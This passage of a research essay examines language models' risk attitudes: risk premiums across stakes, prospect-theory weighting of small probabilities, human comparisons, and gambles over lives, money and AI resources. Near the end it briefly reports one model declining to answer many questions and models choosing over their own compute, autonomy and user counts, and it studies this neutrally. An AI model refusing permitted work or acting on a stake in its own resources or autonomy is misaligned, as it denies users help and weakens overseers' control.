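Sonnet 5's caution is larger than it looks. The gamble always pays at least half its expected value, so no sensible chooser could have a premium below −50%, and Sonnet 5's premium is almost halfway to that limit. Bad arithmetic cannot explain the trend, because the prompt stated the gamble's expected value. Fear of ending up with nothing cannot explain it either, because the largest gamble pays at least $5 million.

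### Rising caution can be coherent

A person with logarithmic utility and $10,000 in savings would show the same kind of trend. The risk premium is about −0.01% for the $10 gamble, because it hardly changes the person's total wealth, and −13% for the $10 million gamble, which determines nearly all of it. The person's tastes are the same in both cases, and no choice violates monotonicity.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two figures fit this account well. The other three cautious models are harder to fit, because they already give up 5% or 10% on a gamble between $5 and $15. A logarithmic chooser would give up 5% on that gamble only if their total wealth were about $15. Most of their increase in caution would also come by the time the gamble was worth $100, whereas Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash kept growing more cautious as the payoffs rose.

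Whether or not the trend is coherent, tests at small stakes can't be relied on to predict a model's choices at large ones. GPT-5.6 Sol followed expected value at $10, but it would take a sure $9.3 million over a gamble with an expected value of $10 million. A fund manager who wanted the highest expected return would lose $700,000 on average from that choice.

### Smaller gambles

A second experiment in the same study seems at first to contradict the trend. Mikaelson and colleagues gave models bare even-odds gambles with no story attached, at expected values of $4, $20, $100 and $200. They also varied how far apart the two payoffs were. In the widest gambles, the model would win either nothing or twice the expected value. Converted to risk premiums, the results for those gambles are:

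| Model | Expected value $4 | Expected value $200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −5.0% | −5.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −5.0% | −5.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −7.4% | −7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −5.8% | −13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −9.6% | −17.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −15.0% | −38.4% |
| Kimi K3 | −19.6% | −31.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | −31.2% | −67.6% |

The top three models' results stayed flat as the payoffs grew, but the payoffs grew only fiftyfold. If GPT-5.6 Sol's eight-point change in the larger experiment was spread evenly over each tenfold increase, a fiftyfold increase would produce a change of about two points. Judging from the scores, the sure amounts in the widest gambles appear to have been about 10% of the expected value apart, which is too coarse to detect a change that small. So the models could still grow more cautious at millions of dollars, even though their results were flat up to $200.

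Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk neutrality up to $10 million in the first experiment, but here it gave up 38% of the value of a $200 gamble. The wider gap between the payoffs explains part of the difference, but interpolating to a gamble of the same shape as in the first experiment still gives a premium of roughly −16% at $200. Llama's written reasoning may help explain the rest. It often wrote that the prompt did not specify anyone's attitude to risk and then picked a default, which changed with the stakes. The first experiment's prompt printed the expected value, which may have steered Llama towards a risk-neutral default. Either way, its flat line in that experiment is weak evidence that it ignores the size of payoffs in general.

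### From risk premiums to long shots

To estimate what these premiums would mean for a long-shot bet, we need a utility function that reproduces them. The usual choice is *constant relative risk aversion*, under which

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r),

with the logarithm taking over at r = 1. The coefficient r measures caution, so r = 0 is risk neutrality and r = 0.5 is square-root utility. If the payoff alone counts as wealth, a chooser with a fixed r has the same percentage premium at every scale.

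For example, if the gamble's expected value is set to 1, the payoffs are 0.5 and 1.5. With r = 1.9, they are raised to the power −0.9, which gives 1.866 and 0.694, an average of 1.280. A sure amount of 0.76 raised to the same power also gives 1.280, so the premium is −24%, the same as Sonnet 5's at $10 million. By the same method, a premium of −5% corresponds to an r of about 0.4, −8% to 0.6 and −15% to 1.1.

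Whether r is above or below 1 matters greatly for long shots. Utility has an upper limit only when r is above 1, and that limit keeps the probability required to accept a bet above some minimum, however large the payoff.

A long shot usually pays nothing, and when r is 1 or more, the formula makes a total wealth of zero infinitely bad. The chooser would then refuse any bet with the slightest chance of losing. To avoid this, we can give the chooser some background wealth w. For a sure amount c and a prize S, the probability threshold becomes

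p* = [1 − (1 + c/w)^(1−r)] / [1 − (1 + S/w)^(1−r)].

When r is above 1, the denominator approaches 1 as the prize grows, so the threshold probability never falls below 1 − (1 + c/w)^(1−r). The table gives the thresholds for giving up a sure $10 when background wealth is $10,000. That wealth is too small relative to a $10 million gamble to change the coefficients measured with that gamble.

| Premium at even odds | r | Prize $1 million | Prize $1 billion | Unlimited prize |
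|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | 0.4 | 0.004% | 0.00006% | no floor |
| −8% (GPT-5.6 Sol at $10 million) | 0.6 | 0.0075% | 0.0004% | no floor |
| −15% (Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at $10 million) | 1.1 | 0.027% | 0.015% | 0.010% |
| −24% (Sonnet 5 at $10 million) | 1.9 | 0.091% | 0.090% | 0.090% |

On these figures, a chooser as cautious as Sonnet 5 would keep $10 rather than take a 1-in-1,200 chance of a prize, however large the prize. With the coefficient of Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, the lowest acceptable chance for any prize would be about 1 in 10,000. Even the least cautious chooser in the table would refuse the one-in-a-million ticket for $20 million, because it would need a chance of about 1 in 158,000 to accept.

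These estimates extrapolate from even odds, and a model that exaggerates or ignores small probabilities would have quite different thresholds. They also depend on the assumed background wealth. If it were $100 instead of $10,000, the two floors would rise to about 1% and 8%, and we could not tell from the $10 million gambles which wealth figure was right.

It is doubtful whether Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have a floor at all. A coefficient of exactly 1 gives a premium of −13.4%, and their premiums are roughly −15%. The gap is smaller than the 2.5% step between sure amounts, so a slight measurement error could put either model on the other side of 1. Sonnet 5's coefficient is well above 1. GPT-5.6 Sol's is below 1 at $10 million, but its caution was still growing with the payoffs, so its coefficient might exceed 1 at larger ones.

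### People playing for real money

People also grow more cautious as payoffs rise, but in the best-known experiment they did so only when the money was real. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 people, most of them students, ten choices between a safer lottery paying $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person would pick the safer lottery four times. Holt and Laury then multiplied every payoff by 20, 50 or 90, using both real and hypothetical payoffs.

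| Payoffs | Average safe choices, hypothetical | Average safe choices, real |
|---|---|---|
| Original | not tested | about 5.2 |
| 20 times | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 7.2 |

At 90 times the original payoffs, six of the 18 participants refused the riskier lottery until its $346.50 prize was certain. When people returned to the small payoffs, their caution fell almost to its original level. Their winnings had little effect on these later choices, which suggests that they judged each lottery by its payoffs and not by their total wealth.

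Participants who played for high real stakes had always faced the small payoffs first, which could have affected the result. Holt and Laury later published new data without this order effect. *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well* cites extensive evidence that larger payoffs in this task make people more risk-averse.

Caution grew much faster in these people than in the models. The utility function that Holt and Laury fitted to the real-money choices is

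U(x) = (1 − exp(−0.029 x^0.731)) / 0.029.

Its relative risk aversion passes 1 at a payoff of about $130. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seem to reach that level only when payoffs are in the millions.

Neither people nor models show constant absolute risk aversion over such a wide range of payoffs. Holt and Laury found that a version of this model that roughly fitted the small lotteries predicted nine safe choices when the payoffs were multiplied by 20, but people made six. A chooser with constant absolute risk aversion and Opus 5's premium of −5% at $10 would already have a premium of −48% at $1,000.

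Holt and Laury's function also gives a reason to distrust the floors calculated above. It has a ceiling, so it too implies a probability floor, which is about 14% for a sure $10. If that were right, people would keep $10 rather than take a 1-in-10 chance of a billion dollars. Yet many people buy lottery tickets at odds of one in many millions. The function describes choices with payoffs up to a few hundred dollars and chances of 10% or more, and it fails badly outside that range. The floors for models rely on the same kind of extrapolation and could be just as wrong.

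### Copied from people or trained in?

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the models' growing caution and are unsure which is right. One is that models reproduce a human pattern from their training data. But the models' payoffs were hypothetical, and Holt and Laury's participants did not become more cautious as hypothetical payoffs rose. A model that copied people's answers to such questions would therefore stay equally cautious as payoffs rose, as Qwen3-8B does. The caution could still come from other writing in the training data, such as financial advice or accounts of real decisions about large sums.

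The other possible cause is post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, which might teach more caution when more is at stake. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested how such training affects risk-taking in Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. They trained one version on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, then asked both it and the original model how much of a sum they would put into an investment with an even chance of doubling or disappearing.

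| Sum available | Share invested before training | Share invested after training |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 70% | 18% |
| $100 | 54% | 31% |
| $500 | 53% | 28% |

The training made the model more cautious at every amount. However, the trained version invested a larger share of $500 than of $10, while the untrained version became more cautious as the amount grew. This is evidence that post-training can cause caution in general, but it doesn't support the idea that post-training makes caution increase with the amount.

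The investment question is also a poor measure of risk aversion. On average, the investment returns exactly the amount put in, so a risk-averse chooser should invest nothing and a risk-neutral one has no reason to prefer one amount over another. Across the 30 older models that Ouyang and colleagues tested, the average share invested stayed roughly steady as the sum rose to $500, but individual models were often erratic. Llama 2 70B, for example, invested 7% of $10, 50% of $100 and 1% of $500.

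Models may also react to large numbers as such. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate. They multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard theory, this only changes the units and should not affect play. Yet the scaling changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models. The results show that the size of the numbers can affect a model's choices even when the incentives are the same, but the games were not gambles, and the mixed directions do not suggest a general rise in caution.

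The small bare gambles provide some evidence against this explanation for two models. Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 were closer to risk-neutral when the payoffs were 100 or 200 tokens than when they were the same number of dollars, so the numbers alone cannot explain their caution. The other models with usable results treated tokens and dollars alike.

Two experiments would help distinguish the three explanations. Running the $10 to $10 million test on a model before and after post-training would show whether post-training creates the trend. Stating the same payoffs in cents would make every number a hundred times larger without changing what the payoffs are worth, so a model that reacts to the size of the numbers should become more cautious.

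## What do models do when the probability itself is very small?

No published experiment appears to vary the stated odds of a bet over several orders of magnitude, so there is almost no direct evidence on how language models treat a chance of one in a million. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds and left tiny chances of an extreme payoff or backfire to later work. They note that people do not weigh outcomes in proportion to their probability. If models are similar, tests that use only middling odds will miss part of their attitude to risk.

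Experiments with enormous payoffs don't necessarily test very small probabilities. Zhang and colleagues varied the stakes over 98 orders of magnitude. But in one question from their benchmark, reprinted in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses between an 86% chance of $28,000 and a 78% chance of $890,000, and loses $70,000 if the gamble fails.

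The 20-toss coin game of Huang and colleagues included a prize with a 1 in 524,288 chance, but the models priced the whole game rather than that prize alone. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from curves that researchers fitted to models' choices at ordinary odds.

### How people weight small probabilities

People tend to give small stated probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes this with a *weighting function*. The chooser multiplies the value of a prize by a weight w(p) instead of by its probability p. The standard formula is

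w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. A γ below 1 inflates small probabilities, and a γ above 1 shrinks them. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) reports Tversky and Kahneman's estimate that people have a γ of 0.61 for gains.

A person with this curve treats a 1% chance like a 5.5% chance and a 50% chance like a 42% chance. For the 1% chance, 0.01^0.61 is 0.060 and 0.99^0.61 is 0.994. Their sum is 1.054, which becomes 1.090 when raised to the power 1/0.61. Dividing 0.060 by 1.090 gives 0.055.

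Prospect theory also has a value function, which for gains is x^0.88 in the same estimates. Together, the two functions explain why someone might both gamble and play safe. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) illustrates this with two classic choices. A person who follows these formulas values a 5% chance of $100 at about $10, and so prefers it to a sure $5. The same person values an 80% chance of $4,000 at only about $2,270, and so prefers a sure $3,000. The pattern reverses for losses. Using the separate estimate for losses, a γ of 0.69, the person would pay about $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, which makes insurance attractive too.

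The curve has a much stronger effect on the one-in-a-million ticket for $20 million. It gives the prize a weight of 0.022%, about 219 times the stated probability. The ticket's certainty equivalent is then about $1,400, although its expected value is $20. Hardly anyone would pay $1,400 for such a ticket, so the formula probably fails at these odds even for people.

Overweighting small chances does not by itself violate monotonicity, since the weight still rises with the probability. For bets with several prizes, the 1992 version of the theory applies the weights to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least $100. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) notes that this keeps the theory consistent with stochastic dominance. But the value function has no upper limit and every chance above zero gets a positive weight, so someone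 who followed these formulas exactly would be fanatical in the technical sense.

### Curves fitted to models' choices

Researchers usually estimate the weighting and value functions together. *LLM economicus?* (2024), an early example with GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, fitted both to certainty equivalents and checked whether the models were consistent in where they switched. Joint estimation works only if the gambles have different probabilities. Versions of prospect theory fit eight of nine models best in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, but every gamble had even odds, so the fits provide no evidence about small probabilities.

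Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, report the reverse of the human pattern. They gave GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 a gambling task that 120 people also played. One of ten red and blue boxes hides a gold coin, and the player bets on that box's colour. According to the fitted curves, all five models treated high probabilities as even higher and low probabilities as even lower. The ratio of one colour to the other ranges from 6:4 to 9:1, so the stated chances range from 10% to 90% and never come near 1%.

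This may reflect good play more than misjudged odds. The best choice in the task is always the more common colour, whether its chance is 60% or 90%. The models picked it almost every time, while people often did not, especially at 6:4. A curve fitted to such consistent choices could easily make it look as if the models believed the more common colour was nearly certain. The models' bets fit this reading too, since o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90% of what they could at every split, close to the strategy that maximises expected winnings. The rarer colour also offered no larger prize, so the task contained nothing like a long-shot bet.

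Ge and colleagues mostly found the opposite with their three pairs of gambles, where the lowest chance of winning is 10%. Six of seven frontier models had a γ between 0.80 and 0.89, which means they overweighted low probabilities as people do, but less strongly. GPT-4.1 had a γ of 2.17, which means it treated a 10% chance as if it were about 0.75%. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies and seemed to underweight low probabilities in the first and overweight them in the second, where its γ was 0.81.

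A γ is also hard to interpret without the value function. Ge and colleagues use x^σ, where a lower σ makes large prizes less attractive. When p is tiny, w(p) is close to p^γ, so the smallest prize for which a chooser would give up a sure amount c is about

c × p^(−γ/σ).

A low σ can therefore cancel the effect of a low γ. The table applies this to the one-in-a-million chance and a sure $10. The first row for people uses Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, and the second uses those of Ge and colleagues.

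| Chooser | γ | σ | Smallest acceptable prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1 | 1 | $10 million |
| People, 1992 estimates | 0.61 | 0.88 | $144,000 |
| People, Ge and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.87 | $2.8 million |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.87 | $3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.82 | 0.85 | $6.1 million |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 1.16 | 1.33 | $1.7 million |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.79 | $300 quadrillion |

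The Qwen and Olmo models made nearly identical choices on the stated gambles, with a correlation of at least 0.98. Under the complete formulas, Olmo would accept a smaller prize than Qwen, even though γ alone implies that Qwen inflates small probabilities and Olmo shrinks them. The formula matched GPT-4.1's choices poorly, with a correlation of 0.55, so its $300 quadrillion figure means very little. None of the gambles given to these models had a chance of winning below 10%, so the prizes in the table are only extrapolations from the formulas.

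*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found even larger differences between models. It used lotteries that the economist Tomomi Tanaka and colleagues had designed for people, with no probability below 10%. Prospect theory fitted two of the seven models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, too poorly to give reliable estimates. For the other five, γ was 0.58 for Mistral 7B, 0.81 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.87 for Qwen2.5-32B, 2.89 for GPT-5 Mini and 3.65 for Qwen2.5-7B. A 10% chance would count as 14% under Gemini's curve and as 0.14% under GPT-5 Mini's.

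Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini to reason in writing but forbade them to calculate expected values. This helps isolate any underlying attitude to probability, but it also rules out the method that newer models increasingly use for such choices. GPT-5 Mini might therefore behave quite differently without the ban.

### Odds in words

Wang and colleagues then replaced the numbers with phrases such as "likely" and "doubtful". To work out what each of 14 phrases meant to each model, they had it choose between, for example, a 40% chance of a sum and a "likely" chance of the same sum, and looked for the percentage at which it picked each option half the time. They put the matching phrases into the original lotteries, first in one option and then in both. The models' choices became less consistent and the fitted parameters changed.

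If a phrase had a fixed numerical meaning for a model, swapping it for the number should have changed little. Part of the change may come from the substitution itself, because two phrases in the same lottery can have values that do not add up to 100%. The researchers rescaled the values for their calculations, but the model saw only the phrases. Either way, a weighting curve measured with percentages may not apply when a user describes the odds in words.

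The phrases don't cover long-shot odds either. People read even those for the lowest probabilities, "very unlikely" and "highly unlikely", as about 10%, which is 100,000 times as likely as one in a million. If a user calls both a failed job application and a lottery win "highly unlikely", the model has to infer how small a chance the user means in each case.

Earlier results also varied by model. *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (2024) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to play lottery games 300 times. Claude overweighted small probabilities, while Gemini's weighting was balanced. Claude was still risk-averse overall, as were the other two models.

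### Lottery-like assets and random gambles

Financial researchers often study probability weighting through *skewed* assets, which usually return little but occasionally return a great deal. In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) tested the preferences of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro for such lottery-like choices. They also assigned the models investor profiles, such as a loss-averse or an overconfident investor. These profiles brought loss aversion, herding, extrapolating from trends and anchoring on an initial number to human levels or beyond, but probability weighting is not among the traits listed.

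A model that prefers skewed assets might be overweighting chances below 1%, or it might value the largest return so highly that it would take the asset even if it weighted those chances accurately. To tell which, a researcher would have to vary the probability and the return one at a time.

Zhu and colleagues included some chances below 1%, but not to study long shots. They had Gemma 2 9B choose repeatedly between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100, with randomly drawn probabilities. About one new gamble in 50 would have had less than a 1% chance of paying $100. The researchers then smoothed the results over a width of about nine percentage points, which would hide any special treatment of chances below 1%. The top prize was also only twice the middle one, so even the gambles with the smallest chances of $100 were very different from a $20 million lottery.

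### A bet on prime numbers

A model's choice can imply a tiny probability even when the bet has ordinary odds. In *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, the blogger kosti offered several models two bets on one roll of a 1,024-sided die. Bet A paid 50 if the number was prime, and bet B paid a varying amount if it was not. kosti told the models to maximise their expected winnings and reply with only a letter. This was a small test on a personal blog, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence about models in general.

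There are 172 primes up to 1,024, so bet A wins about 17% of the time. If a model switches between the bets when B pays b, its choices imply that the chance of a prime is

b / (50 + b).

A model that knew the correct chance would switch from bet B to bet A when B paid about 10. Claude Sonnet 4 hardly ever switched until B paid about 0.005, which implies a chance near 1 in 10,000. When B paid 0.01, bet A had an expected value of about 8.4 and bet B less than 0.01, so choosing B gave up almost all the expected winnings. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 erred in the other direction and behaved as if primes were more common than they are.

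When kosti asked the models directly for the probability of a prime, again without reasoning, they all gave estimates close to the truth, so Sonnet 4 did not overestimate how rare primes are. It more likely picked the bet with the better chance of winning and gave little weight to the payouts. A model that chooses this way would also refuse nearly every long shot, and a researcher could mistake the refusals for a carefully chosen probability floor.

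### Why ordinary odds cannot settle the question

Two weighting functions can be almost impossible to tell apart at ordinary odds and still disagree enormously about long shots. The main alternative to Tversky and Kahneman's formula comes from the economist Drazen Prelec. *Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* (2026) gives both formulas. With the parameters renamed to avoid a second γ, Prelec's is

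w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^a).

If a is 0.53 and b is 1.08, this curve stays within 1.5 percentage points of Tversky and Kahneman's curve for people at every probability from 5% to 95%. The two then separate quickly:

| Stated chance | Weight, Tversky and Kahneman | Weight, Prelec |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79% | 80% |
| 50% | 42% | 41% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% |
| 5% | 13% | 14% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 4.9% |
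| 1 in 1 million | 0.022% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0003% | 0.46% |

At a probability of one in a billion, Prelec's curve gives a weight about 1,400 times the other curve's. Suppose two people each follow one of these curves, and both value a sum of money as that sum raised to the power 0.88. To give up $10 for a chance of $20 million, the person following the other curve needs odds of at least about 1 in 1.2 billion, while the person following Prelec's would accept odds as low as about 1 in 10^46.

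It would be hard to tell these two choosers apart with more tests at ordinary odds. For a gamble with a $100 prize, their certainty equivalents differ by at most about $1.50 at probabilities between 5% and 95%. The token game of Mikaelson and colleagues used steps of 5% of the top payoff, which would be $5 here. A much finer price list might detect the difference, but it wouldn't show whether either formula holds at one in a billion.

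The curves separate because Prelec's weight falls more slowly as the probability approaches zero. For very small probabilities, Tversky and Kahneman's formula is close to p^0.61, so a chance 1,000 times smaller gets a weight about 68 times smaller. Under Prelec's formula, going from one in a million to one in a billion makes the weight less than three times smaller. *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles* (2026) shows that this difference matters to a gambler who follows prospect theory and must decide when to stop playing an unfair game. The best plan has a finite value under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, but the value may have no upper limit under Prelec's.

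Even for people, researchers have not measured the weights given to probabilities below 1%. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) applies a third formula, which earlier researchers had fitted to people's choices, to a chance of one in a million. For the typical person, the formula gives that chance a weight of about 0.2%, roughly eight times what Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives. For the most extreme participant, it gives about 3%. The paper warns that these figures are extrapolations.

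The same formula can give very different results for the same data. Ge and colleagues fitted prospect theory to their human participants in two ways that handled losses differently. Both fit about equally well, but the first put γ at 0.79 and the second at 0.13. The first gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of 1 in 55,000, and the second gives it a weight of 1 in 20. The second also gives a 10% chance a weight of only 1.1%, which implies that people would prefer a one-in-a-million chance of a prize to a one-in-ten chance of the same prize. Ge and colleagues attribute the problem to how the second version handles losses, because it cannot separate loss aversion from how decisively people choose. They advise against treating the fitted values as precise.

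A model that calculates expected values has no probability-weighting curve to extrapolate to very small probabilities. But tests at ordinary odds still cannot show whether it ignores chances below Buffon's cutoff.

Some existing tests would need only different numbers to cover very small probabilities. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), the model decides whether to recommend a bet on the outcome of a scientific study, with a possible gain of 19, 9, 4 or 2 points against a loss of 1. A risk-neutral chooser should accept when the chance of winning is above 5%, 10%, 20% or 33%, respectively. A gain of 999,999 points would lower that break-even chance to one in a million. However, the model has to estimate the chance of winning on its own, so a refusal could reflect either a low estimate or a high threshold for accepting.

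Stating the odds explicitly would remove most of this ambiguity. A researcher could fix the chance of winning at one in a million, offer a sure $10 as the alternative, and raise the prize until the model chose the ticket. A chooser with the Prelec curve above would switch at about $1,400, one with Tversky and Kahneman's curve at about $144,000, and a risk-neutral one at $10 million. A chooser that treats the chance as zero would never switch. The researcher could also compare "0.0001%", "1 in 1,000,000" and "one in a million", since the last is also an everyday expression for something that will practically never happen.

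## Do thresholds carry over from money to lives, computing power and autonomy?

Several recent models show the same attitude to risk with most other goods as they do with money, but others, notably Claude Opus 5, do not. The main evidence comes from 21 conditions in which Mikaelson and colleagues varied who would benefit from a gamble and what was at stake. Every gamble had even odds, so the results apply to ordinary risks rather than long-shot bets.

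### Bare numbers as a baseline

The 21 conditions use different units, and their outcomes are not equally far apart. In one scenario, a school district's average test score will be either 58 or 82, for an expected value of 70. No sensible chooser would settle for less than 58, so the risk premium cannot fall below −17%. In the token game, which pays 20 tokens or nothing, it could fall to −100%. The researchers therefore measure where the certainty equivalent lies between the worst and best outcomes:

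u = (certainty equivalent − worst outcome) / (best outcome − worst outcome).

A risk-neutral chooser has a u of 0.5. A certainty equivalent of 64 points on the school test or 5 tokens in the token game gives a u of 0.25.

Some of a model's caution comes from the numbers alone, as the bare $4 to $200 gambles showed. The researchers used each model's answers to those gambles to fit a formula that predicts u for a bare gamble of similar size and shape. They subtracted this prediction from the u observed in a scenario to find the shift that the story caused. A negative shift means more caution. They counted a condition as having moved a model only if the shift, allowing for measurement error, was larger than half a step of the price list.

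Qwen3-8B has no baseline because its answers to the bare gambles gave no usable switching points. Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 answer the bare gambles differently in tokens than in dollars, so their shifts in the token conditions are less reliable.

### Who benefits, and what the tokens buy

Eight of the 21 conditions use the token game, in which the model chooses for itself, for another AI, or for a person whose preferences it has to estimate. The table gives the certainty equivalents when the tokens buy nothing. With steps of one token, a risk-neutral model usually scores 9.5.

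| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-8B | 9.50 to 9.64 | 9.46 to 9.50 | 9.50 to 9.58 |

Five models were more cautious for a person than for themselves. Llama's difference may mean little, because it could come from a change in how the model breaks ties. The differences for Kimi, Opus and GLM are too large to be explained by tie-breaking.

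Kimi's difference of nearly two tokens would matter much more for a long shot. Suppose one chooser has a certainty equivalent of 9.60 tokens and another 7.76, and each values a payoff by raising it to a fixed power. To give up 10 tokens for a one-in-a-million chance, the first would need a prize of about 23 million tokens and the second about 1.6 billion. These figures are extrapolated from a coin flip, and Kimi may not follow such a rule at all.

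The researchers then told the models what the tokens would buy. For an AI, more tokens meant either more GPU cores (the processors that run it) or stronger steering of its future answers towards helpful behaviour. For a person, each token was worth $10. Of the 42 comparisons with usable data, 20 showed a reliable change, and in 18 of those the model became more cautious. Opus's certainty equivalent for its own tokens fell by 0.51 when they bought GPU cores and by 1.06 when they bought steering. Gemini didn't respond to either, but its certainty equivalent fell by 0.67 when a person stood to gain money. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to any of the three.

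The effects of changing the beneficiary and changing the stakes were roughly additive. Gemini's certainty equivalent fell by 0.39 tokens when it chose for a person and by another 0.67 when the tokens became money, and the full change was 1.06. If this holds more widely, testers could predict the combined effect of two changes after measuring each one separately.

These shifts look smaller when compared with the baseline of bare numbers. For a bare gamble of this size, Opus's certainty equivalent would be about 8.9 tokens, between its results for itself and for a person. None of its eight token conditions differed from the baseline by more than 0.04 on the normalised scale. Opus therefore distinguishes between beneficiaries, but the baseline would still have predicted each of its choices fairly well.

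### Thirteen realistic scenarios

The other 13 conditions describe a decision in some detail. In six of them, the model acts for people, choosing a medical treatment, a pension fund, a crop, a way to build a subway, a school curriculum or a wildlife programme. The remaining seven concern an AI's own computing speed, user ratings, energy supply, training data, tools, autonomy or number of users.

Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered nearly all of the 13 scenarios as if they were bare numbers. Opus 5 became more cautious in nine of them. Its largest shift, −0.44, came in the scenario about autonomy, where the gamble lets the AI make either 10 or 80 of every 100 decisions without human review. This shift puts its switching point close to the worst outcome, and in one reply Opus took a guaranteed 14 decisions over the gamble, which averages 45. In the scenario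 about its number of users, the shift was −0.31, and Opus would accept about 8 million guaranteed users instead of a gamble averaging 26 million.

Opus may have refused the gamble because it saw little benefit in having more than a few independent decisions, rather than because it was cautious about risk. In its reply about autonomy, it wrote that it did not value such decisions for their own sake. A chooser who saw so little benefit in more of them would refuse whatever its attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate these two explanations. They left out the newer Opus 5.5 because it refused to answer so many of the questions.

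The pension scenario was the only one that shifted the choices of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini and DeepSeek, and all three became more cautious. The paper is inconsistent about Sonnet 5, reporting no shift in one place and a shift on this scenario in another. In this scenario, the model manages teachers' retirement savings and chooses between a guaranteed annual return and a fund that will return either 12% or 2% a year for a decade. The two rates average 7%, but compounding makes the fund's average payoff equal to that of a guaranteed 8%. Over the decade, a dollar grows to $3.11 at 12% and $1.22 at 2%, for an average of $2.16. In one reply, GPT-5.6 Sol took a guaranteed 5.5%, which gives $1.71.

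On the measure of caution used for the coin flips for up to $10 million, a chooser who accepts 5.5% has a coefficient of at least 2.3. GPT-5.6 Sol's coefficient in those coin flips was about 0.6, which gives no probability floor. A chooser with $10,000 in the bank and a coefficient of 2.3 would keep $10 rather than bet it on any chance below about 1 in 770, however large the prize. One reply is weak evidence, but it illustrates how the same model could have a floor in one role and none in another.

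The medical scenario comes closest to a choice about lives. One treatment gives every patient 8.5 more years on average, while the second gives half of the patients 15 years and the rest 2. For a policymaker with thousands of patients, this is hardly a gamble, since the average will be close to 8.5 years either way. So a model's neutrality here doesn't show that it would gamble with a single life, or on a small chance of saving a million.

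### Older and newer models

Older models reacted to the stories much more often than newer ones in four of the seven families that Mikaelson and colleagues compared. The table shows how many of the 21 conditions affected each model. The figures for the last three families come from subtracting the other four families' figures from the published totals.

| Family | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
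| Claude Sonnet (4 and 5) | 11 | 0 or 1 |
| GPT (4o and 5.6 Sol) | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini (2.5 Pro and 3.8 Flash) | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and V4 Pro) | 5 | 1 |
| Llama, Kimi and GLM together | 26 | 39 or 40 |
| All usable conditions | 65 of 131 | 43 of 141 |

The overall decline comes entirely from the first four families. In the other three, stories changed the newer models' answers more often than the older models' answers.

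Those three newer models may not be erratic, however. Llama 4 Maverick took more risk than at baseline in all 21 conditions, and 15 of the shifts were large enough to count. But its baseline was unusually cautious, and in 20 of the 21 conditions its choices were within 0.05 of risk neutrality. Testing it with bare dollar gambles would have made it look far more cautious than it is in any realistic setting. Its choices in one realistic setting would have predicted its choices in most of the others.

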